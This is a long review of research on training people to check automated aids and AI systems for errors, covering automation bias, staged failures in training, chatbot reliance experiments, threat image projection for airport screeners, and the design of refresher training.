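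Making an answer easier to check also seems to help more than a general warning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a language model's answers. When the answers came with sources, people relied less on the wrong ones and more on the right ones. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A doubtful reader can look up a source, whereas an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contained inconsistencies, presumably because they could see that something was wrong.

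### Labelling work as AI-generated

A label saying that an AI system produced something is a weaker kind of warning. European law now requires such labels in some cases, partly on the theory that people who know the source of a text or recommendation can take it into account when judging it. Labels do affect opinions. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated exam questions as slightly less relevant and less well worded when a label attributed them to ChatGPT. But these ratings were only opinions, and a lower opinion of the questions does not necessarily lead to closer checking.

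In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether a label helps professionals correct a mistake. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and asked what grade it deserved. A list stated which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and half that an AI system had.

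If the AI label had worked as a warning, teachers would have corrected the AI system's grades more thoroughly. With the lenient grade, the label made no significant difference. With the harsh grade, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up 1.38 points from the fair grade on average, and the AI label increased this distance by about 0.3 points, or 22%. This increase is small compared with the error that remained under either label. Even teachers who thought the harsh grade came from a colleague left roughly half of its three-point error uncorrected, although they had the list of correct answers.

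Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence in an AI system, but the evidence for this is weak. They asked about the grader's competence only after the teachers had settled on a grade. They also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI label made the grader seem more competent.

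The increase was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the differences between groups were uncertain. Still, the results don't suggest that people who are comfortable with technology need no preparation.

Megalokonomou and the other researchers are now developing a course for teachers on overseeing AI. In *AI blind spot* (2026), Monash Business School's article about the experiment, Megalokonomou says it is "not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong" and that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong. The experiment did not test this claim, since none of the teachers received a warning about errors. But the one briefing that clearly reduced errors among Skitka's students took a similar approach, describing the mistakes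 people make with an aid as well as the mistakes the aid makes.

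## Letting trainees experience rare failures

Besides describing an aid's mistakes, a trainer can stage a few for trainees to experience. This is usually necessary because a good aid is unlikely to fail by itself during a course. If an aid gets one fault in 1,000 wrong, a practice session with ten faults has about a 1% chance of including an error by the aid. People who train without staged failures therefore tend to experience their first one on the job.

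Earlier experiments had found that even one failure can sharply reduce people's trust in a machine. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology, including Manzey, used the AutoCAMS simulation to test whether failures during training also make people check the machine more.

### Two unreported faults in ten

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students in two four-hour sessions on different days. In the first session, the students learned to find and repair faults by hand. This had to come first because someone who can't diagnose a fault alone is unlikely to notice when a diagnostic aid is wrong. In the second session, they were introduced to the aid, which raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it. They practised with it for three 20-minute units containing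 ten faults in all.

The experimenters told every student that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout practice, so they had only the briefing. For the other half, it failed to report two of the ten faults and diagnosed the other eight correctly. To make sure these students noticed when the aid missed a fault, the experimenters had them write down every fault that occurred and told them after each unit how well they had detected faults.

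The test took place the same day, lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid dealt correctly with the first nine. It failed to report the tenth and the thirteenth, and it gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. Bahner and colleagues counted an omission error if a student did not acknowledge an unreported fault before a reading, such as the oxygen level, passed the outer limit of its range.

| | Briefing only | Briefing and two failures in practice |
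|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at the first unreported fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission errors at the second unreported fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

Students who had experienced failures in practice looked at about a third more readings while the aid was reporting no faults than students who had only been briefed. Most of them caught the first fault the aid failed to report, while most of the briefing-only group missed it, although both groups had heard the same warning. The gap had almost disappeared by the second unreported fault. By then the briefing-only group had experienced a real failure, and they seem to have learned about as much from it as the other students had from the staged ones.

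The training therefore helped only with the first failure. A company could reasonably let its staff learn from that failure at work if it would do little harm, but if it could kill someone, it is worth considerable effort to let them experience it in a simulator first.

### How much 21 people can show

The percentages for the first unreported fault imply 2 errors among 11 students who had met failures and 8 among 10 who had not. Fisher's exact test, which suits numbers as small as these, gives the probability that chance alone would divide the errors at least this unevenly. Ten of the 21 students made the error. If the training had no effect, any ten of the 21 were equally likely to be the ones who made it, and there are 352,716 ways to choose ten people from 21. The number of ways that put two or fewer of them in the trained group is

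C(11,0) × C(10,10) + C(11,1) × C(10,9) + C(11,2) × C(10,8) = 1 + 110 + 2,475 = 2,586

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Dividing 2,586 by 352,716 gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.007, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

The size of the benefit is much less certain. The true error rate could plausibly lie between 5% and 48% for the trained students and between 49% and 94% for the others, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percentage points. If one more trained student had missed the fault and one more untrained student had caught it, the p-value would have risen to 0.06, above the usual threshold. Bahner and colleagues excluded one student for not following the procedure and analysed the other 23, but these counts include only 21 of them.

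The figures for the second unreported fault are even less precise. The 22.2% is presumably 2 students out of 9, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 55%. The best reading of the result is that students learned as much from one real failure as from the training, but this is uncertain.

It is also unclear which part of the training helped. Bahner and colleagues say the written records and feedback were a way to make the staged failures noticeable. If the other students got neither, the trained students had also practised looking for faults and been told how well they did. Feedback on performance did not improve the detection of failures at Banaras Hindu University, so it probably doesn't account for the whole effect. There is only weak evidence that the training helped by making students check more. The true difference in checking between the groups could be anything from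 almost nothing to about nine readings a minute, and students who caught the first unreported fault had not been checking significantly more than students who missed it.

### Protection only where the aid failed

The two silences in practice did not make students check the aid's diagnoses more. Over the first nine faults, the verification score averaged about 0.6, with no difference between the groups. At the end of the test, the aid recommended a wrong repair, and 74% of all students ordered it. The two groups did equally badly.

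By that point, even the students who had only been briefed had experienced two faults during the test that the aid did not report. All the students had recent evidence that the aid could fail, yet most still followed its instructions. The comparison between the groups is less informative because both had now experienced failures, but the result strengthens the case that unreported faults do not teach people to doubt a diagnosis.

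The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked earlier diagnoses more thoroughly. Their average verification score on the first nine faults was 0.89, compared with 0.49 for those who followed the aid. About 80% of the commission errors came from students who skipped part of the check. In the other 20%, students opened every reading they needed and still followed the aid, as some people did in the later experiments by Manzey and colleagues. Training that makes people open more readings is unlikely to help those who already open all of them.

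In 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper of the Berlin group reported an experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice. Trainees who experienced these errors went on to check diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that the aid might fail. But they did not look at the system any more often when the aid reported no fault, as they would have needed to do to catch a fault it had missed.

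A 2008 journal article from the same research group, on 24 participants, also found that people who experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked significantly more. Even these people checked less than complete verification required, and five of all 24 participants (21%) still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. With twelve people per group, five errors could hardly show whether the training prevented any, because the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five had occurred in one group.

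Users of these aids seem to form separate expectations about whether the aid will give advice and whether that advice will be right. Researchers who study simple alarms similarly distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on as normal while it is silent. Someone whose smoke alarm goes off whenever they make toast may start ignoring it, but still assume there is no fire when it is silent. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) make the same distinction for the first failures of decision aids, associating wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency.

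Researchers still dispute how separate these expectations are. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust of one function of a system spread to its other functions, which appears to contradict the Berlin results. Both findings could be true if people distrust the whole machine but change only the checking habit that failed. To catch an unreported fault, people have to look at the gauges when nothing seems to be happening, while to catch a wrong diagnosis they have to open particular readings after an alarm, so practice at one doesn't obviously improve the other.

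Bahner and colleagues think it is good for people to distinguish between functions, because they can then save their effort for the unreliable ones. That is right when people know which functions are unreliable, but the students in their study had no good reason to trust the diagnoses, which simply had not failed yet.

A later experiment with 45 people suggests that training with only one kind of failure may be harmful as well as incomplete. The participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process control system. Some had an aid that found and correctly diagnosed every fault, some had an aid that sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis, and others had an aid that sometimes failed to detect a fault. A week later, they all faced both kinds of error in a three-hour test. Automation bias was very high when people who had trained with undetected faults met a wrong diagnosis. Overall,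 wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than undetected faults did.

If an aid fails only by giving no diagnosis, every diagnosis it does give is correct. Trainees who work through ten faults, two of them without a diagnosis, therefore also see eight correct diagnoses, and may learn to trust the aid's diagnoses. The 45 participants' levels of trust differed after training but became similar during the test, so asking trainees how much they trusted the aid would not have revealed what they had failed to learn.

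### When nobody points out the error

Much of the recent work on this subject concerns chatbots. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they can't tell a wrong answer from a right one and can see many errors without learning from them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters.

In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and said how sure they were. They then got advice on five of the questions. About half of them discussed each question with a language model for up to five minutes, without knowing that the researchers had told it which answer to argue for. For some students the model was right in the first four conversations, and for others it was wrong in all four. In the fifth,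 it always argued against the correct answer that the student had been most sure of. Some students saw the correct answer after every conversation and others never did. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer in the fifth:

| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Never saw the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

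Students who saw the answers learned from the model's errors. For those who did not, four errors in a row made no measurable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Almost half of them still gave up a correct answer after advice from a model that had been wrong every time, although they had been 95% sure of their answers on average and the instructions had told them that the model might be wrong and that they should think critically.

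The 67% figure should also concern trainers, because students who had seen the model proved right four times gave up a correct answer far more often than students who had the same conversations without feedback. Confirming that an aid is right seems to make people more likely to accept its next error. A course in which an instructor only shows trainees the aid's correct answers could therefore leave them less prepared than a course that gives no feedback on the aid's answers.

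Feedback helped less when students knew little about the question themselves. In the first experiment, the last question was one they had been unsure about, and 61% adopted the model's answer even though they had just seen it proved wrong four times. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because these students were close to guessing, but the model clearly still had some influence. Exposure to failures may therefore help people least when they rely on an aid because they can't judge the matter themselves.

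Some people also sense that an aid is unreliable and follow it anyway. In the second experiment, where nobody saw the correct answers, students who had used the consistently wrong model reported more frequent errors than students who had used the consistently right one. Yet 89% of them accepted its last answer, compared with 90% of the other group. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) warns against treating trust and checking as opposites, and suggests that people's use of chatbots depends more on how vivid recent errors are than on any settled level of trust.

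These experiments show, better than the Berlin experiments could, that people need to be given the right answer to learn from a failure. They don't test rare failures, though, because learning to ignore an adviser that is always wrong is easier than learning when to check one that is nearly always right.

Outside the laboratory, people react to chatbots' errors in different ways. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed users about how their trust had changed after they met hallucinations, which are false statements that language models produce in fluent, plausible prose. About half (49%) reported no change, 20% a slight loss of trust and 31% a large one. Some of those who reported a large loss had never heard of hallucinations and probably lost their trust when they saw an example during the survey. For people like them, even a single demonstration may be worth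 including in a course, though losing trust in a chatbot does not necessarily mean that they will make a habit of checking its answers.

### Being fooled and being told

In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) uses a theory from research on persuasion to explain why experiencing errors should work better than hearing about them. In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people can build resistance to an argument by meeting a weak version of it and working out what is wrong with it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. Giving people more reasons for what they already believe protects them less. Komissarov considers telling students that AI systems hallucinate to be one of these weaker defences, and argues that students learn to judge an AI system's output only after it has fooled them and they have felt the consequences.

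Komissarov has informally observed students in several courses go from enthusiasm through frustration to more selective trust, but calls the theory untested for AI. The Berlin experiments come fairly close to a test, since they compared people who experienced failures with people who were only told about them. The results support the claim that experiencing failures has an effect beyond that of a warning.

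They also conflict with another part of the theory. Studies of persuasion have found that inoculation gives "umbrella protection", so people also resist arguments they never practised against. In AutoCAMS, protection against unreported faults did not extend to wrong diagnoses, or vice versa. Rejecting a bad argument may draw on a general readiness to argue back, which people can apply to other topics, while supervising an aid requires specific checks at specific moments. A conversation with a chatbot involves some of both, so it is hard to predict whether being fooled by an invented reference will make a student quicker to notice a faulty calculation.

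### Which failures, and how many

Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include a failure of every function the aid performs. For an alarm that also diagnoses faults, that means at least one fault that the alarm misses and one that it misdiagnoses. By the same reasoning, a course on an AI system that summarises documents should include a summary with a false statement and another that leaves out something important. The experiments don't show how finely a trainer has to divide the functions. It's unclear, for example, whether a pharmacist who has seen an aid recommend the wrong dose would also become more careful about the drug interactions it lists.

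Errors of omission probably need extra attention because they are harder to see. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of three AI agents that rates videos of teaching. Experts reviewed a mix of correct ratings and ratings with planted errors. They caught 51% of the errors where the system reported something that was not there, but 40% of those where it missed something that was.

The Berlin students saw the aid fail on two of ten faults, and nothing suggests that this is the best number. A single failure during the test was apparently enough for the students who had only been briefed. In *Misuse of automation*, a follow-up to these experiments, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures affect its users more strongly than its correct performance does, which also suggests that a few failures can have a large effect.

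Seeing more failures may lead people to avoid a useful tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

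The bids fell by 22% between the first group and the last, while the tool's success rate fell by 44%, from 90% to 50%. People noticed the additional errors but responded only about half as much as a simple calculation would suggest. Whether the errors came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference, although Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy ones to put people off more. The experiment measured whether people wanted to use the tool, so it can't show whether extra failures would make them check its output more.

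A trainee who sees two failures in ten may also conclude that the aid is wrong 20% of the time. Instructors could correct this by explaining afterwards that they staged the failures, and giving the real rate. This might undo some of the benefit, and the Berlin experiments did not include this step. Bahner and colleagues also did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so some of the trained students' vigilance may have been a general suspicion of the aid.

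Leaving failures out of training also carries a risk, as an experiment with radiologists illustrates. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

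No group saw an error among the first ten cases, so the experiment can't show how much the flawless start contributed. But a demonstration on ten well-chosen cases is a common way to introduce staff to a new tool. If a flawless start has even a modest effect, such a demonstration would prepare staff poorly for the next 40 cases. Adding one wrong suggestion to the demonstration, and then revealing it, would take almost no effort.

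### How obvious, and with what feedback

Trainees will notice a glaring error, but they may learn from it only that the aid makes glaring errors. A subtle error is closer to what they will face at work, but many will miss it. The Berlin procedure suggests a solution. The students wrote down every fault they noticed and then heard how well they had done, so they could learn something even from a failure they had missed. If Komissarov is right about the value of being fooled, a trainee who sees the correct answer just after accepting a wrong one may learn more than a trainee who spotted the error at once.

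Experts need this feedback too. The experts in EduPanel caught 44% of the planted errors overall and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. By the formula given earlier, their d′ was z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13, so they could tell wrong output from right, but far from perfectly. They also seldom acted on their doubts, revising 21% of their own ratings where the system was wrong and 17% where it was right. In a training course without feedback, they would have learned nothing from more than half of the staged failures, or would have had a mistake confirmed.

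Feedback should also explain why the aid failed, because trainees will otherwise find their own explanation. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom system that deliberately gave students false answers from chatbots they had set up. A separate AI model graded each student's instructions to the chatbot on how clear, specific and coherent they were. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be factually wrong but kept it fluent and in the same style. Students could not switch this off, and the screen did not show that it was happening.

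The method produces plausible errors easily, and every student encountered some. But the errors stopped once the student's instructions were good enough. A child could reasonably conclude that a chatbot with good instructions gives accurate answers, which is false and would encourage the complacency that the errors were meant to prevent. Trainers who stage failures should make some of them occur regardless of how well the trainee performs.

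In medicine, recent articles recommend staged failures more often than they test them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review of AI in sepsis treatment, proposes simulations in which the AI system deliberately gives wrong recommendations. It would combine these with a rule that doctors assess the patient before seeing the system's assessment, and a pause whenever the two disagree. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026) proposes simulator training for clinicians and AI systems working together, modelled on the simulator hours required of airline pilots. It notes that eye surgeons already rehearse for a rare surgical complication, the loss of the gel that fills the eye.

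Neither proposal is accompanied by a trial. The best direct evidence for them is still a few experiments, each with about two dozen students who supervised a simulated spacecraft for an afternoon.

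## Keeping the effect once work begins

Once trained staff go back to work, a good aid gives them hundreds of correct recommendations for every wrong one. The feedback-loop model predicts that the benefit of a staged failure will then wear off. The Berlin experiment with unreported faults could hardly have detected this, because its students took the test on the same day as the training.

### One failure, then twenty correct diagnoses

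Manzey and colleagues examined the problem in their second AutoCAMS experiment, in which they also asked people what they had just seen. The 88 engineering students spent about four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand, and had to pass a skills test on another day. They then used the most automated version of the aid in a short practice run, where it worked perfectly. The experimenters also warned everyone that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and told them to cross-check every diagnosis before confirming it, according to Reichenbach and colleagues' earlier account of the same experiment.

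The experimenters randomly assigned the students to four groups of 22. For two of the groups, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault. Students who accepted this diagnosis would soon have learned they were wrong, because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. The aid then worked correctly for either a short run of five faults (half an hour) or a long run of 20 faults (two hours), before giving another wrong diagnosis. The other two groups had the same runs without the early failure, so the wrong diagnosis at the end was their first. All the students expected to work for two and a half hours, so they could not anticipate when the session would end.

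Students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour and at the end. Manzey and colleagues report trust and checking for the two long-run groups. In the group that had no early failure, trust started high, rose while the aid worked, and dropped after the final failure to slightly below its starting level. In the group that had an early failure, trust fell sharply at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten faults but never reached the other group's level. The second failure reduced it again, but by less than the first.

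Students who had experienced an early failure checked the aid more than the others for the whole two hours, even while their trust in it was recovering. Their average verification score was 0.974, compared with 0.920 for students who had not experienced one, so they skipped about 3% of the necessary readings instead of 8%. The true gap is plausibly between 1 and 10 percentage points. A manager who asked these students how much they trusted the aid would have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

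However, the students without an early failure also checked about as much at the end of the two hours as at the beginning, so the long run produced no measurable complacency for the early failure to prevent. The experiment shows that extra checking can continue through 20 correct diagnoses, but not that it would continue in conditions where other people's checking declines.

The table shows how many students in each group followed the wrong diagnosis at the end:

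| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

Across both runs, 2 of the 44 students with an early failure made this commission error, compared with 9 of the 44 without. Manzey and colleagues found the difference statistically significant, although Fisher's exact test gives a two-tailed p-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold. Nearly all the difference comes from the short run. After the long run, the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 25 percentage points to an increase of about 16.

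Manzey and colleagues conclude that the students' persistent checking reduced their risk of a commission error. That is plausible, but the students made too few errors after the long run to confirm it. The gap narrowed partly because students without an early failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. Complacency should have led to more errors, so this was probably chance. More checking also could not have helped the students who opened the readings without taking them in.

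### The first-failure effect

A first-failure effect occurs when people handle an aid's first error much worse than its later ones. If the effect is strong, a single staged failure during training could provide most of the benefit.

The short-run groups support the idea, as do the students in the earlier Berlin experiment who had only been briefed, most of whom missed the first unreported fault while few missed the second. But the error rate at a first failure varies widely. In the first AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 43% of the students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. In the second, only 14% of students without an early failure did so after a similarly long run of correct diagnoses. The simulator was the same and the students had similar training, so a trainer cannot use either figure to predict how many staff will make an error at a first failure.

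A first failure also does not always make people more wary. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) tested 26 drivers, some of whom already used the system, which keeps a car at a set speed and a set distance from the car in front. The paper reports that many users have only a rudimentary understanding of the system's limits and trust it too much. After the system failed, the drivers understood it better but trusted it as much as before. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, a single wrong diagnosis sharply reduced trust. Unreported faults did not prepare the Berlin students for a wrong diagnosis, so an aid can have a separate "first" failure for each of its functions.

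Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the effect. Someone who sees an aid fail halfway through a two-hour session has much more reason to expect another failure soon than someone who sees one after three years of using an aid.

### Limits that drivers are told about but never meet

Trainers cannot stage every failure, so they have to describe some instead. Research on adaptive cruise control suggests that people gradually forget failures described to them unless they also encounter them.

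For *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 drivers different descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control system. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment. One group of 17 read a correct description, another read an idealised one that left out the system's problems, and the third read about additional problems that never occurred. They all drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

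The drivers' understanding of the system converged on the correct description, whichever one they had read. Problems they had read about but never met tended to drop out of their understanding. The drivers also did a visual task while driving, and Beggiato used their pace on it to measure how alert they were to possible trouble. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers who had read the idealised description did so only after a problem had surprised them. Drivers who had read about the additional problems were already less alert to them on the second drive.

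The warnings about additional problems were false, so drivers who stopped expecting those problems were learning correctly. The experiment cannot show whether people also forget real limits within weeks if they happen not to encounter them.

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) had 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drive the same route on real roads ten times over two months. Trust and acceptance rose and levelled off after the fifth drive, about three and a half hours in. Meanwhile, the drivers tended to forget limits they had read about in the manual but not experienced.

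The drivers may have forgotten what they read, or they may have remembered it and decided, after ten uneventful drives, that it did not apply. Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodic reminders, and Beggiato's dissertation suggests showing them on the car's display. Reminders should help drivers who have forgotten, but those who no longer believe a limit applies may need to experience it, ideally in a simulator.

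*Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2023) describes a study of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). Sixteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control drove a simulator four times, about a week apart. Each drive included five events. One group met only routine events, such as slow traffic ahead, while the other also met rare ones, such as a car straddling two lanes. The second group understood the system better throughout, and the first group needed four sessions to reach the level the second reached after one.

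With so few drivers, the size of this advantage is very uncertain, and understanding was tested with a questionnaire, which does not show that the drivers would have braked in time. Still, the result suggests that trainers should include rare situations from the first session instead of saving them for an advanced course. Experienced drivers also tend to be weaker at understanding the system's limits, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models of ADAS Technology*, which studied 39 people who had recently bought a car with the system.

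### Planting rare targets in ordinary work

Airport security screeners also have to stay alert through long periods when nothing is wrong. People miss targets more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

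Many airports respond with threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. But screeners who rated a sample of the pictures for that study found visible flaws in 24% and unrealistic scenarios in 26%.

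Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe the system's daily use in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. When a screener spots a planted threat, the software immediately reveals that it was false. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take further training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not. However, the two groups of airports may differ in other ways, and the performance data are classified.

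Planted images also make it easier to measure an individual's performance when failures are rare. At one European airport, 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million planted images over four years, or roughly 1,650 each. About 100 images were enough for a reasonably reliable score if they were difficult enough. The scores predicted how well screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

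Wolfe and colleagues tried a different schedule in 2007. People searched simulated baggage for guns and knives, which rarely appeared, and received no feedback. Midway through the session, the experimenters inserted a short burst of images, half of which contained a weapon, and told people after each response whether they were right. People who had this burst missed fewer of the rare weapons.

Becker and colleagues compared a burst of this kind with targets scattered through the session. They had 102 students look for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T. One version added a burst of 50 extra trials halfway through, and half of them contained a T. The other scattered 50 extra trials among the ordinary ones, and all of them contained a T. Students learned the right answer after every extra trial. Both methods improved detection of Ts in the ordinary trials by a similar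 amount, with hardly any false alarms.

Three more experiments used scattered targets and had students look for two letters, T and O. Detection rose from 68% to 76% in one experiment and from 69% to 74% in another. But when every planted target was the same letter, students became no better at finding the other one. Eye-tracking suggested that this was because the planted targets drew students' eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them search more of the display. Protection was similarly narrow in the AutoCAMS experiments.

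Checking an aid resembles this kind of search in that errors are rare and people stop expecting them after long uneventful periods. Planted errors could correct that expectation in both cases. But a screener has to look at every bag, whereas someone with an aid can accept its advice without looking at the evidence. The aid's specific answer may also persuade people, and its errors, such as false sentences in a summary, need not look alike. Search experiments therefore support the idea of planting errors but give little indication of how much it would help.

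Their rates of planted errors are also far too high for most workplaces. Becker and colleagues planted one target for every five ordinary trials in their first experiment and one for every three in the others. Even at the lower rate, a clerk who receives 100 recommendations a day would meet 20 planted errors daily. If the aid is really wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, the clerk would meet a real error only once every ten working days.

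*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives another reason for restraint, because it found that planting known cases in a breast-screening task did not improve detection over having two people screen the images. Planting might still help someone who works alone, but an employer who can already afford a second screener has less to gain from it.

### Designing a refresher

These studies don't establish a fixed interval between refreshers. Extra checking lasted for two hours in AutoCAMS, and drivers lost knowledge of some limits within two months. An employer with access to usage logs could calculate verification scores from ordinary work and schedule a refresher when they fall below the level the job requires. This would miss people who open the evidence without taking it in, so the employer would also need to plant an occasional error or ask a few questions after a decision.

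People who know that a particular case is a test will probably check it more carefully than usual. A sensible compromise is to tell staff that errors will be planted, but not when. This gives them a reason to check every recommendation, and it would be fairer than a secret test, particularly if the results affect their jobs. Airport screeners work under roughly this arrangement.

The software should reveal each planted error as soon as the person has accepted or rejected it. In the last experiment by Becker and colleagues, planting without feedback improved students' detection only of the letter the researchers planted often. With feedback, students also improved somewhat at detecting the letter the researchers planted rarely.

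Giving feedback on every ordinary case as well could be counterproductive. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They found that rarity mainly makes people less willing to report a target, without making them measurably worse at telling targets from other things. This reluctance was greater in studies that gave feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Similarly, the students who gave up a correct answer on a chatbot's advice may have learned not to expect errors after repeatedly seeing the chatbot proved right.

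The evidence for this is indirect, because Caruso and colleagues mostly compared results across studies that also differed in other ways. They had usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that met their criteria, and found signs that small studies exaggerated the effect of rarity. Still, it would be reasonable to give immediate feedback on planted errors and summarize ordinary results periodically.

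Planted errors must not reach a patient or customer. If software plants an error in a real drug recommendation and fails to withdraw it, a pharmacist who accepts the recommendation could give someone the wrong dose. Inserting a complete case that is invented or already closed is safer. Becker and colleagues suggest this for radiology, where scans with known cancers could appear among a radiologist's ordinary work. Using such cases matters even more for errors of omission, because staging one in a live case would require the software to withhold a genuine alert.

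Planting errors often may also lead people to treat real ones as drills. Suppose the clerk's employer plants one error a week. Over ten working days, the clerk then meets two planted errors and one real one, so any error they notice is twice as likely to be planted as real. The clerk should have to respond the same way in either case, and learn only afterwards whether the error was planted.

The clerk would also see errors three times as often as the aid makes them, and might begin to reject good advice. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer. An employer can reduce this risk by publishing the aid's error rate without the planted errors and by tracking how often staff reject correct recommendations. If those rejections rise and staff don't catch more errors, the planted errors are doing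 harm.

Telling people about an aid's problems in advance should also help them keep using it. In Beggiato's simulator experiment, drivers given the idealised description lost trust in the cruise control as they met its problems, and did not regain it. Drivers given the correct description met the same problems, but their trust grew steadily.

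## Teaching how a particular tool works and where it fails

The correctly informed drivers in Beggiato's experiment presumably kept trusting the cruise control because they already knew where it would perform poorly. Tool-logic training applies this idea to other aids by teaching people how a particular aid produces its output and when it tends to be wrong. A warning that an aid can fail may make people check more, but tool-logic training should also help them decide what to check.

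A course can teach how the aid works, its overall error rate, or the kinds of case in which it is wrong unusually often. Knowing how the aid works may let people work out for themselves when it will go wrong. For example, a driver who knows that cruise control relies on a forward-facing sensor can guess that it may lose the car ahead on a bend. Knowing the overall error rate helps people decide how much checking is worthwhile on average, but not which outputs to check. Knowing the kinds of case in which the aid is most error-prone helps them choose those outputs.

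### What users gain from knowing the weak cases

Suppose an aid assesses insurance claims. It is right about 95% of ordinary claims but only 60% of claims from abroad, which make up 100 of every 1,000. It therefore gets 45 of the 900 ordinary claims wrong and 40 of the 100 foreign ones, so its overall accuracy is 91.5%. A check takes five minutes and always exposes an error, and an uncaught error takes 30 minutes to fix. The table shows the cost of four ways of checking 1,000 claims:

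| Claims the user checks | Errors caught | Minutes spent checking | Minutes spent fixing uncaught errors | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2,550 | 2,550 |
| All | 85 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 100 at random | 8.5 on average | 500 | 2,295 | 2,795 |
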